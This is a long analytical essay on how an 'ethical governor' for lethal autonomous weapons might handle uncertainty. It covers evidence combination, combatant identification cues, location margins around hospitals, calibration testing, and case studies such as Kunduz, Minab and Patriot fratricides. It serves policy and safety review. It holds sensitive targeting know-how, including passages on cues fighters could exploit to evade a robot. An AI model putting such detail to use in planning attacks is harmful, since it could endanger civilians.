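Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979, with an example about two doctors who disagree over a diagnosis. The same problem is more alarming in a weapon. Suppose that a person must be a farmer, a medic or a fighter. One source gives 0.99 to "farmer" and 0.01 to "fighter". Another gives 0.99 to "medic" and 0.01 to "fighter". "Fighter" is the only answer to which both sources give any mass. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting mass, which is 0.9999 of the total, and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1. The governor would receive a belief of 1 that the person is a fighter, which passes any threshold, even though each source gave that answer only 0.01.

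Defenders of the theory reply that the inputs are at fault. If the first source really has ruled out "medic" and the second really has ruled out "farmer", then "fighter" does follow, and Bayes' rule would give the same result. But the sources should not have ruled those answers out. If each source assigns 0.01 less to its most likely answer and 0.01 to the one it had excluded, the combined belief in "fighter" drops from 1 to about 0.005. Devitt cites similar advice from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Stephan Hartmann, who say that ruling out a real possibility in advance means pretending to have stronger evidence than one has.

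This reply works as a defence of the mathematics but is less reassuring about software. A classifier trained only on farmers and fighters has no class for medics, so it gives "medic" a mass of zero even though nobody decided to exclude it.

Shafer proposed discounting each source for the chance that it is unreliable. If an engineer moves a tenth of each source's mass to "unknown", the belief in "fighter" falls to about 0.01 and its plausibility to 0.06. The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed a different rule, which moves the conflicting mass to "unknown" and doesn't scale up what is left. The belief in "fighter" is then 0.0001 and its plausibility is 1, which means almost total ignorance about whether the target is a fighter. That seems the right result when the sources disagree so completely. Philippe Smets kept the conflicting mass as a separate quantity. A governor could block an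 attack whenever that quantity is large, whatever the belief in "fighter".

Any of these changes would probably prevent the bad result in Zadeh's example. But they give different answers when the evidence conflicts less sharply, so a reviewer who knows only that a system uses Dempster–Shafer theory can't tell how it will treat a target its sources disagree about.

### Ranges and the end that matters

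Imprecise probability applies Bayes' rule to a range of inputs. Suppose an army knows only that between 2% and 20% of the people in an area are combatants. If the sensor in the first example flags someone, the probability that the person is a combatant is between 27% and 82%. After the two independent reports, it is between 93% and 99.4%.

With a threshold of 0.95, the midpoint of that last range passes but the lower end doesn't. For an assertion that permits an attack, the lower end is the right one to compare with τ, because if it passes, the probability is at least τ for every base rate that the army considers possible. Nothing in the evidence makes 11% a better guess than 4%, so a designer who uses the midpoint is relying on a precise figure that the evidence doesn't support.

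For an assertion that forbids an attack, the governor should use the upper end of the probability range. If the chance that a soldier is surrendering is between 2% and 30%, and the governor blocks any attack with more than a 5% chance of hitting someone who is surrendering, it should use the 30% and block the attack. This follows from the earlier argument for a high threshold on "enemy vehicle" and a low one on "mosque". In Dempster–Shafer theory, belief is the lower end of the range and plausibility is the upper end, so the governor should use plausibility for these assertions.

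If an army knows nothing about the base rate and lets it lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow the range, and the robot will never fire. Somebody therefore has to set a lowest credible base rate, which influences the outcome in much the same way as picking a single figure. The sensor's error rates need ranges too. If it might flag 10% of civilians in dusty weather instead of 5%, the lower end of the range after all three pieces of evidence falls from 93% to 87%.

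A range shows a commander how uncertain an estimate is, which a single number can't. An estimate of 96% from a well-studied area is less risky to act on than one that is the midpoint of a wide range, and only the first should satisfy a threshold of 0.95.

### Different reasons for a score of 0.5

A perception system could give each of three people a score of 0.5 for being a combatant. The first is obscured by a dust cloud, and the system has almost no information about the person. The second appears to be carrying a rifle in drone video, but a trusted informant says he is a shopkeeper with a broom. The third is in clear view, and every source agrees that he is guarding a farm with a rifle, which both fighters and farmers in the area do.

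The first case is ignorance, and a closer look would probably help. The second is conflict. One of the sources is wrong, so it would help to find out which. A third opinion that depends on either of them would make matters worse. The third case is ambiguity. A sharper camera would only confirm what everyone already agrees on, and the doubt will remain until the man does something that farmers don't do.

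A Bayesian probability of 50% does not distinguish the three people. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the first from the others by assigning a belief near 0 and a plausibility near 1, and it can show the second as a large conflicting mass if the designer keeps that mass. An imprecise probability would give a wide interval for the blur and could give a narrow one for the man at the farm. To preserve these differences, the evidential reasoning step would have to post more than one assertion about identity on the governor's blackboard. It could post "sources conflict" or "image quality is poor" alongside "target is not identified", and the true-or-false rules could use those assertions with their logic unchanged.

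### What counts as evidence of combatant status

Arkin asks for strong evidence of hostility before an attack, ideally from several sources. Possession of a weapon isn't enough, and likelihood ratios help to explain why. If 90% of fighters in a rural area carry rifles but so do 30% of civilians, carrying a rifle has a likelihood ratio of only 3. If 5% of the people there are fighters, seeing someone with a rifle raises the probability that they are a fighter from 5% to 14%.

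Shooting at troops is much stronger evidence, even though most fighters are not doing it at any given moment. Suppose that, in an hour of watching, a robot would see 10% of fighters and one civilian in 10,000 fire at troops. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so seeing a person fire raises the probability that they are a fighter from 5% to 98%. A cue is strong if few civilians show it, and the share of fighters who show it matters less.

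The detector's errors limit that strength, even when the cue is legally decisive. If, for one civilian in 1,000, the software mistakes fireworks, a hammer or shots at a wedding for an attack, the likelihood ratio falls to about 100 and the probability to about 84%.

Some cues seem relevant but are weak evidence. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier concludes that a person is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The conclusion is correct, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier had no good reason for it. Devitt also lists reasons someone might give for believing that two combatants are inside an abandoned building: earlier surveillance, experience of tracking the same people, footprints that match the tread of enemy boots, and steam coming from a window. The steam shows that somebody is inside, but that could equally be a family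 sheltering there. The footprints are better evidence, unless civilians in the area wear army-surplus boots. A system that only counted cues would give the steam as much weight as the surveillance.

Machines do best where the cues are physical. Devitt gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. Its criteria include whether an object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between set limits. Devitt argues that this is safe because only offensive weapons could meet the criteria. On this argument, the chance of a false match is close to zero, so the likelihood ratio is very large. Nobody has a comparable list for people. Devitt notes that fighters can conceal their status by leaving off their uniforms, hiding their weapons or travelling with a child. They have more reason to do so once they know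 which cues a robot uses.

Identifying targets is also difficult because civilians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't shoot her, but Devitt notes that an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. Herding goats is ordinary behaviour, and a radio is weak evidence by itself. Her words over the radio would have been strong evidence, but a camera can't pick them up. Even a system that intercepted and understood every word would only have become more certain that she was helping the enemy, and doubt about that was not why the soldiers held fire.

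## Dealing with uncertainty about where the target is

A robot that has correctly identified an enemy convoy still has to work out where the convoy is. The three prohibitions that mattered in the prototype's two test scenarios all depend on location. One forbids attacks on enemy units outside the mission boundaries, and the other two protect hospitals and cultural property. The collateral damage estimator also depends on location, because it counts the people and buildings within range of each weapon.

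Each of these checks compares an estimated position with a map, and either can be wrong. A drone works out a target's position from its own position, the direction of its camera and the distance to the target. If the camera angle is wrong by a tenth of a degree, a target five kilometres away will appear about nine metres from its true position. The orders define the edge of an attack zone, so the map shows that edge incorrectly only if someone loads the wrong coordinates. A hospital's outline on the map can also be out of date, because the hospital may have added a wing since someone drew it.

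### A margin of 15 metres

Suppose the protected boundary around a hospital crosses a road, and a robot estimates that an enemy truck is 15 metres outside it. The errors in such estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 10 metres of the truth. The truck is inside the boundary if the estimate is wrong by more than 15 metres in that direction, which is 1.5 standard deviations:

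P(inside) = Φ(−15/10) = Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.067

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A governor that used only the best estimate would conclude that the truck was outside and let the attack go on to the next check. But about seven in every hundred trucks with this estimate would be inside.

A chance constraint deals with this by capping the probability:

P(inside) ≤ δ

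The designer chooses the cap, δ. A cap of 5% would block the attack on this truck, but a cap of 10% would not. If the errors are normally distributed, the cap is equivalent to a safety margin that grows in proportion to their standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of being inside at an estimated 15 m outside | Margin for a 5% cap | Margin for a 1% cap | Margin for a 0.1% cap |
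|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.13% | 9 m | 12 m | 16 m |
| 10 m | 7% | 17 m | 24 m | 31 m |
| 20 m | 23% | 33 m | 47 m | 62 m |

For an attack zone, the margin lies inside the boundary, so the target has to appear well within the zone. Uncertainty therefore has the same effect as making every hospital larger and every attack zone smaller. If a zone is 40 metres wide and the standard deviation is 10 metres, a target that appears to be in the middle has a 95.4% chance of being inside. That leaves a 4.6% chance that it is outside, so with a 1% cap the robot could never fire there.

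Map error widens the margins further. If the hospital's mapped boundary has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the combined standard deviation is about 14 metres, and the chance that the truck is inside doubles to 14%.

Assuming a bell curve is risky, because it gives very large errors almost no probability, and equipment sometimes fails badly. Suppose that one time in a hundred, a navigation fault raises the standard deviation to 300 metres. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the robot would then need a margin of about 385 metres instead of the 31 metres in the table. A designer would probably do better to have the robot detect the fault than to widen the margin.

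### How this differs from a threshold on identity

The two are mathematically similar, since capping the chance that the target is inside at 5% is the same as requiring 95% confidence that it is outside. But the probabilities are estimated differently. Engineers can measure position error by pointing the robot at markers whose location they know, then calculate most of the rest from geometry. A certainty score for "combatant" comes from a classifier whose errors depend on who is in front of the camera. A robot can also gain margin by waiting for the truck to drive another 20 metres down the road, but waiting may not help it determine whether a man in ordinary clothes is a combatant.

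The governor has to check the target's identity and location separately, since a truck might score 0.99 as an enemy vehicle and still have a 7% chance of being in the grounds of a hospital.

Separate caps for each site can also add up to more risk than the designer intended. Suppose a convoy is near a hospital, a mosque and a museum whose protected areas don't overlap. If the cap for each site is 5%, the chance that the convoy is inside one of them could be as high as 15%. A designer who wants 5% overall has to divide that 5% among the sites, perhaps giving the hospital the smallest share.

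### What the convoy scenario took as given

In the prototype's convoy scenario, the hospital, the block of flats and the parked taxi have known positions. The 500-pound bomb damages buildings up to 500 feet away, so the estimator draws a circle with that radius around each possible release position and rejects the position if the circle covers the hospital.

This test treats the circle and the hospital as exact. A position 510 feet from the hospital passes just as one 1,000 feet away does. If the distance between the bomb and the hospital has an error with a standard deviation of 10 metres, a hospital 510 feet away has about a 38% chance of being inside the circle. The search could well end at such a position, because a plan that only just clears the hospital counts as fully compliant.

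A chance constraint would fix this if it used the right position. A full design would check the convoy's position to determine whether the convoy is inside the attack zone, and the bomb's point of impact to determine whether the hospital is safe. If the bomb steers to a set of coordinates, an error in the convoy's position would make it miss the convoy, whereas an error in its guidance or in the map can make it hit the hospital.

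The taxi is the least realistic part of the scenario. At 50 kilometres an hour, a taxi travels about 280 metres in the 20 seconds a bomb might take to fall, so even a position known exactly at release could be badly out of date at impact.

### Records that are wrong

The errors discussed so far are measurement errors, and a robot can estimate their size. It can't do this when a map or database is wrong about what a place is. A robot can locate a building to within a metre, match it to a database entry for a naval base and report high confidence in both, even though the building became a school years ago. The chance constraint doesn't catch this error, because it uses only the probability of being inside a protected area on the map, and a school missing from the map adds nothing to that probability.

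The age of a record is a rough guide to this risk. If, for example, 2% of the buildings in a database changed use each year, a record unchecked for ten years would have about an 18% chance of being wrong. A governor could use that figure to limit its confidence about a building's use, however sharp the image. The published design has no field for the date of a record.

Two American strikes show how errors in position and in records can lead to deaths in protected buildings. Neither strike involved an ethical governor, so they are evidence about the data a governor would have to work with, but not about how well it would perform.

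### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, counted 42 deaths. General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military's investigation that November. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region, published a redacted report in April 2016.

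The crew meant to attack an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, which gave the hospital's location. A missile threat then forced the aircraft several miles beyond its normal orbit, where its sensors were less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates of the headquarters, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. They looked for the nearest large building that roughly fitted the description and found the hospital.

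After the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the coordinates matched the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the one they had chosen by its appearance. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Central Command concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, though none of them knew that the building was a hospital.

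This seems to be the kind of mistake that a governor could catch. The military's record of the hospital was correct, and a computer can easily compare one pair of coordinates with a list. But the list would have to be on board. A governor that took an empty list to mean that no hospitals were nearby would have let the attack through, so a governor should block every attack until someone has loaded the list. It should also block an attack when two sources disagree as badly as the coordinates and the description did. A gap of 300 metres is too large for ordinary sensor error, so either the coordinates or the choice of building must be wrong.

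### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In a July letter to the Pentagon, published by the US Senate (2026), senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. According to the Associated Press (2026), at least one American missile hit the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

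Public evidence makes the site's history fairly clear. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Air Force Times cites, shows that the school was inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found separate entrances dating from 2015 or early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website.

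Much of the account of how the military missed this comes from unnamed officials. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American press coverage, describes an intelligence analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites sources who said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency" at the start of the war.

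Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that reviewers who relied on old records, and didn't compare new satellite photos with earlier ones, had no obvious reason to question the site's military status. That is hard to reconcile with explicit warnings, unless the reviewers and the commanders saw different things. Only the full investigation is likely to resolve this, and President Trump said in July that a conclusive report might not be possible.

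The role of AI is also in dispute. The Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target, and the unreleased findings do not settle this. Unnamed officials said some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

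Maven differs from an ethical governor, which would test a proposed strike against coded rules and could block it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists functions such as target management, computer vision and generative AI, and describes a user choosing a weapon and ordering the strike.

With the same records, though, a governor would probably have permitted the attack. The building was where the database placed it and was classed as a military facility. The database listed no school, so no prohibition on attacking one would have applied, and raising τ from 0.95 to 0.999 would have made no difference. A robot with a correct map could have told the school from the base despite position error, because the gap of about 90 metres is roughly nine times the standard deviation in the truck example. With the prototype's invented figures, the estimator would even have rejected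 the 500-pound bomb for the nearest part of the base, because the school was less than 500 feet away.

A more useful rule would forbid an attack on any fixed site whose record is older than some limit, unless a recent image confirms what the site is. This would delay attacks on many lawful targets, and a person or system able to recognise a playground would have to check the image. The rule would also have to block the attack, not just issue a warning, because the officers in CNN's account reportedly had warnings and went ahead.

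Nobody can choose the age limit sensibly without knowing how often old records are wrong. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't learn from their mistakes unless they assess the effects of operations that use AI. According to Cohen's sources, by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment for the Minab strike, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. If one record in 200 were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five mistakes like the one at Minab, and the certainty scores would not reflect them.

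## Testing whether the stated confidence can be trusted

To find out whether claims scored at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, a reviewer needs a record of past claims and of what each target turned out to be. The usual method is to group claims with similar scores, such as those between 0.94 and 0.96, and work out what share of each group was right. Doing this once for the whole record isn't enough. In the invented record below, claims scored at about 0.95 were right exactly 95% of the time overall.

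| Where the system made the claims | Claims scored at about 0.95 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert, clear day | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Village, clear day | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| Village, dusk | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

In the village at dusk, the system was wrong nearly three times as often as its scores implied. A hundred claims is a small sample, so the true share correct could be from about 78% to 92%, but even the top of that range is below 95%. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in unfamiliar conditions, notes that calibration is often poor in such conditions, and that calibration errors can differ by class, scale and region. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the check for each kind of place, target and weather.

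Researchers often summarise the results as the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of claims in group k and N is the total. This average can hide the errors that matter most to a governor, which acts only on scores above τ. If 2% of a system's claims score above 0.95 and are overconfident by 30 percentage points, while the rest are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only 0.006. A reviewer should look at the top group separately.

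Finding out what the targets really were is harder than the arithmetic. Suppose an army checks 600 of 1,000 claims scored at 0.95 and finds that 570 were right. That is 95% of those checked, but the share for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on the other 400, which may well include the most doubtful cases. In a trial, the testers know what every target is because they chose them.

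### Detectors in fog and at night

Research on self-driving cars offers public evidence on how changed conditions affect calibration, because people can label every car and pedestrian in a photograph. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night. Detection performance fell by as much as 63% and was worst at night. The calibration error of the DETR detector rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, while the YOLO family of detectors stayed much better calibrated. Good calibration in one detector is therefore little reason to trust the stated confidence of another. The test images included only 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night, too few to say much about either.

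Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked for confidence thresholds that would keep one trained detector from missing more than 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the share of missed objects at about 19% in all of them.

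The team used conformal risk control, a method that sets a threshold from labelled examples and guarantees an average error rate. If R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n labelled images, the method picks the highest τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The second term allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. With 99 images, R(τ) has to be about 19.2% or less. The guarantee holds only if new images are like the labelled ones, so the team calibrated separately for each kind of weather.

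Correcting for night produced many more false alarms. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and bringing the miss rate back within the limit led to between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. At that rate, a governor with low thresholds for its prohibitions would hold fire almost everywhere, yet it could still miss a fifth of what it was meant to protect. The method also requires an estimate of the weather, and the team's camera-only estimators could not identify fog.

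These detectors are small and some are several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best current systems. The fog result shows more generally that a threshold can keep errors within the promised rate on average but still exceed that rate in one kind of weather.

A related method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible classes instead of a single score. The set might be "fighter" or "fighter or farmer", and it contains the right class in, say, 90% of cases. A governor could treat a target as identified only when "fighter" is the sole member. But in a test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), where a tenth of the images came from a distorted set, the standard method reached 90% overall but fell short on the images that the underlying classifier handled least reliably. This could happen if, for example, the sets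 were right for 93% of ordinary images and 63% of distorted ones, which still averages 90% because so few images are distorted.

The guarantee can also fail when the images are just as clear but the mix of classes changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by resampling a test set. A robot that moves from a barracks to a market would have this problem because the proportion of combatants is different. The remedy is new labelled data from each place, which an army entering a town is unlikely to have.

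### How many trials it takes

Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need that chance to be 5% or less, which takes roughly 3/p trials without an error.

| Claim about the error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
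|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Suppose testers show a system 300 civilians and it classes none as combatants. Its true error rate could still be just under 1%, and at that rate it would misidentify nearly ten civilians in the town of 1,000 people described earlier. After 3,000 trials without an error, it could still misidentify about one.

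A reviewer who wants results for separate conditions needs many more trials. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of place and five kinds of target make 60 combinations, so supporting an error rate below 1% in each takes about 18,000 error-free trials in total. Even with that many trials, if the true error rate were 1% in every combination, about three of the 60 would pass by luck.

Trials also have to be independent, and images of the same object are not. Suppose that testers take 100 images of each of 30 vehicles. If the errors on any one vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth only about 59 independent trials:

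3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

A test with no errors would then support the claim that the error rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 0.1%. A software update creates a similar problem, because the old trials tested a different system. Engineers may have good reasons to think that an update changed nothing important, but the number of old trials can't replace that engineering argument.

### When the trials are unlike the battlefield

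The calculation applies only to cases like those in the trials. If a tenth of the people a robot meets are of a kind the testers never included, such as farmers carrying tools new to the software, 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about how the system handles them. It could get all of them wrong and have an overall error rate of 10%.

An enemy makes this worse by choosing which cases the robot faces. Suppose a classifier fails on one kind of disguise that made up one in 1,000 of the test cases. Once the enemy discovers that the disguise works, every fighter may wear it. An enemy could also make civilians look like fighters to provoke an attack on them. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on a Canadian defence research project, Bryant (2009) notes that irregular opponents change tactics quickly and carry equipment that soldiers may not recognise. More trials based on an enemy's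 past tactics and equipment would do little to prepare for such changes. Testers can hire people to look for weaknesses, but a failed search shows only that those people didn't find one.

### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system suggests what can happen when automated classification is used in unsuitable conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. But it engaged ballistic missiles only nine times in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. At least eight of the nine engagements succeeded, but Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

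By these figures, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were wrongful, although it shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Friendly flights were so common that even a very low error rate could cause deaths and make a large share of engagements wrongful. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. To show beforehand that the error rate was below one in a million observations, the Army would have needed about three million independent trials without an error. A system that passed that test could still have shot down two or three friendly aircraft.

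The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The computer also relied on the Tornado's lack of reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode.

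The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The aircraft met all the classification criteria, so requiring a closer match to them would not have saved it. The inquiry called for criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

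The second was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reached the same conclusion. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The batteries were of the same type and were watching the same aircraft, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

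Patriot had no ethical governor, and its software has had two decades to change, so these cases can't be used to estimate a modern system's error rate. They do show that a test result is of little use if nobody acts on it. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

### Telling people how reliable the machine is

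The Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. How much they should have trusted it depended on how often it was right, and people seem to be bad at working that out for themselves.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), part of the research that Bryant summarises. They were interested in a rifle-mounted device that sends out a laser query, which a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If there is no answer, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose unit is broken. The Patriot crew faced the same ambiguity with the Tornado.

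The researchers measured how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. From these rates they calculated sensitivity, or how well a person tells the two apart, and response bias, or how ready the person is to shoot. The share of enemies and the harm from each kind of error determine the best response bias, so the researchers could tell whether someone relied on the aid too much or too little. Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, whether or not the belief was right. Telling participants the true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance.

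A later experiment tested ways of displaying the figure. Participants told friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the aid's identification with its reliability. These results are a good reason to show a governor's human supervisor the measured accuracy next to each score, but it has to be the accuracy for the current conditions. In the invented record above, the overall figure of 95% would lead an operator in the village at dusk to trust the machine too much.

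The experiments on disclosure used a simulator. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a live-fire study in which twelve military police shot at targets using an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable and goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of one depended on the other. A machine's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how many mistakes a soldier makes with it. There was no significant effect on missed threats, but a sample of twelve could easily be too small to detect a modest one.

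### Choosing a human error rate for comparison

Arkin argues that lethal robots could do better than soldiers. Testing this requires an error rate for soldiers, but no single rate exists. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each person they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When their instructions led them to expect a threat, they reported more enemies but were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. In a separate experiment, participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. A developer could therefore make a governor look better by comparing it with people who were nervous or badly briefed.

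A governor could match the average human error rate and still make mistakes that the Navy does not accept from its own officers, because that average includes such mistakes. In December 2024, for example, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Task & Purpose reports that the crew had mistaken the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a Navy investigation that found the incident entirely avoidable and traced it to rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent".

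A better baseline would be a well-trained crew with its normal equipment. The crew and the governor should see the same targets through the same sensors, with the same time to decide, and both should be free to hold fire or take another look. Testers would have to count missed targets as well as wrongful engagements, since a machine that never fires makes no wrongful engagements. If a person will supervise the governor in the field, testers should also measure how the two perform together. The operator might catch the machine's mistakes or approve them, as the Patriot crews did.

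### ASIMOV and Autonomy Readiness Levels

In December 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts under ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a research programme on how to test such systems. The programme aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. It doesn't build weapons or write their software. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme lasts 24 months, so it should finish around the end of 2026 if that period began with the awards.

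Lockheed Martin holds one of the contracts, and two of its staff, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman, worked with Arkin and Alan Wagner of Penn State on a scoring system. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues call the scores Autonomy Readiness Levels in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper is undated, but the contract number suggests the funding dates from fiscal year 2025. The group doesn't appear to have published scores for any weapon since.

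The scoring starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that directly, so the group divides it into claims about the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). They keep dividing those claims until each is small enough to check against observations. The result is a branching diagram called an ethics knowledge graph.

For each principle, the weapon gets a number and sometimes a letter. In the group's example for responsibility, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires. An "A", for example, means the weapon actively tries to reduce harm to civilians instead of merely tolerating it.

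The final level depends on three components:

- ethical difficulty, a score for the mission, which the group sets before any simulation
- ethical capability, a score for the weapon based on material such as its design and testing records, also set beforehand
- ethical activity, a score for how the weapon behaves in many simulated variations of the mission

During each run, "test ports" in the simulator record what the weapon senses, how it reasons about the context and how it decides to attack. These records become evidence for the lowest claims in the graph. They could also help check calibration, because the true identity of every simulated target is known. The simulator could run enough variations to reach the trial counts in the table above, but errors on simulated images may not match errors on real ones.

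The published scale does not show how much evidence supports a score. A weapon with 30 clean runs could get the same level as one with 30,000, even though 30 clean runs can't rule out an error rate of 9%. It is also unclear what a "percentage improvement" over legal compliance measures. If it combined fewer wrongful engagements with better record-keeping, a commander couldn't use it to judge the danger to civilians.

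The paper's worked example is the convoy scenario from the 2009 prototype. The aircraft has again "encountered and discriminated" the convoy before the test begins, so identification is still untested. The group could test it by starting each run before the aircraft has identified the vehicles and by including some civilian convoys.

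## Finding how sure law and ethics require an attacker to be

Even if a governor's scores are well calibrated, the commander still needs to know whether a threshold of 0.95, which accepts an error rate of up to one in 20, is high enough. The laws of war contain rules about doubt, but no binding text expresses them as a percentage.

### The treaty rules

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the treaty's rules as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty.

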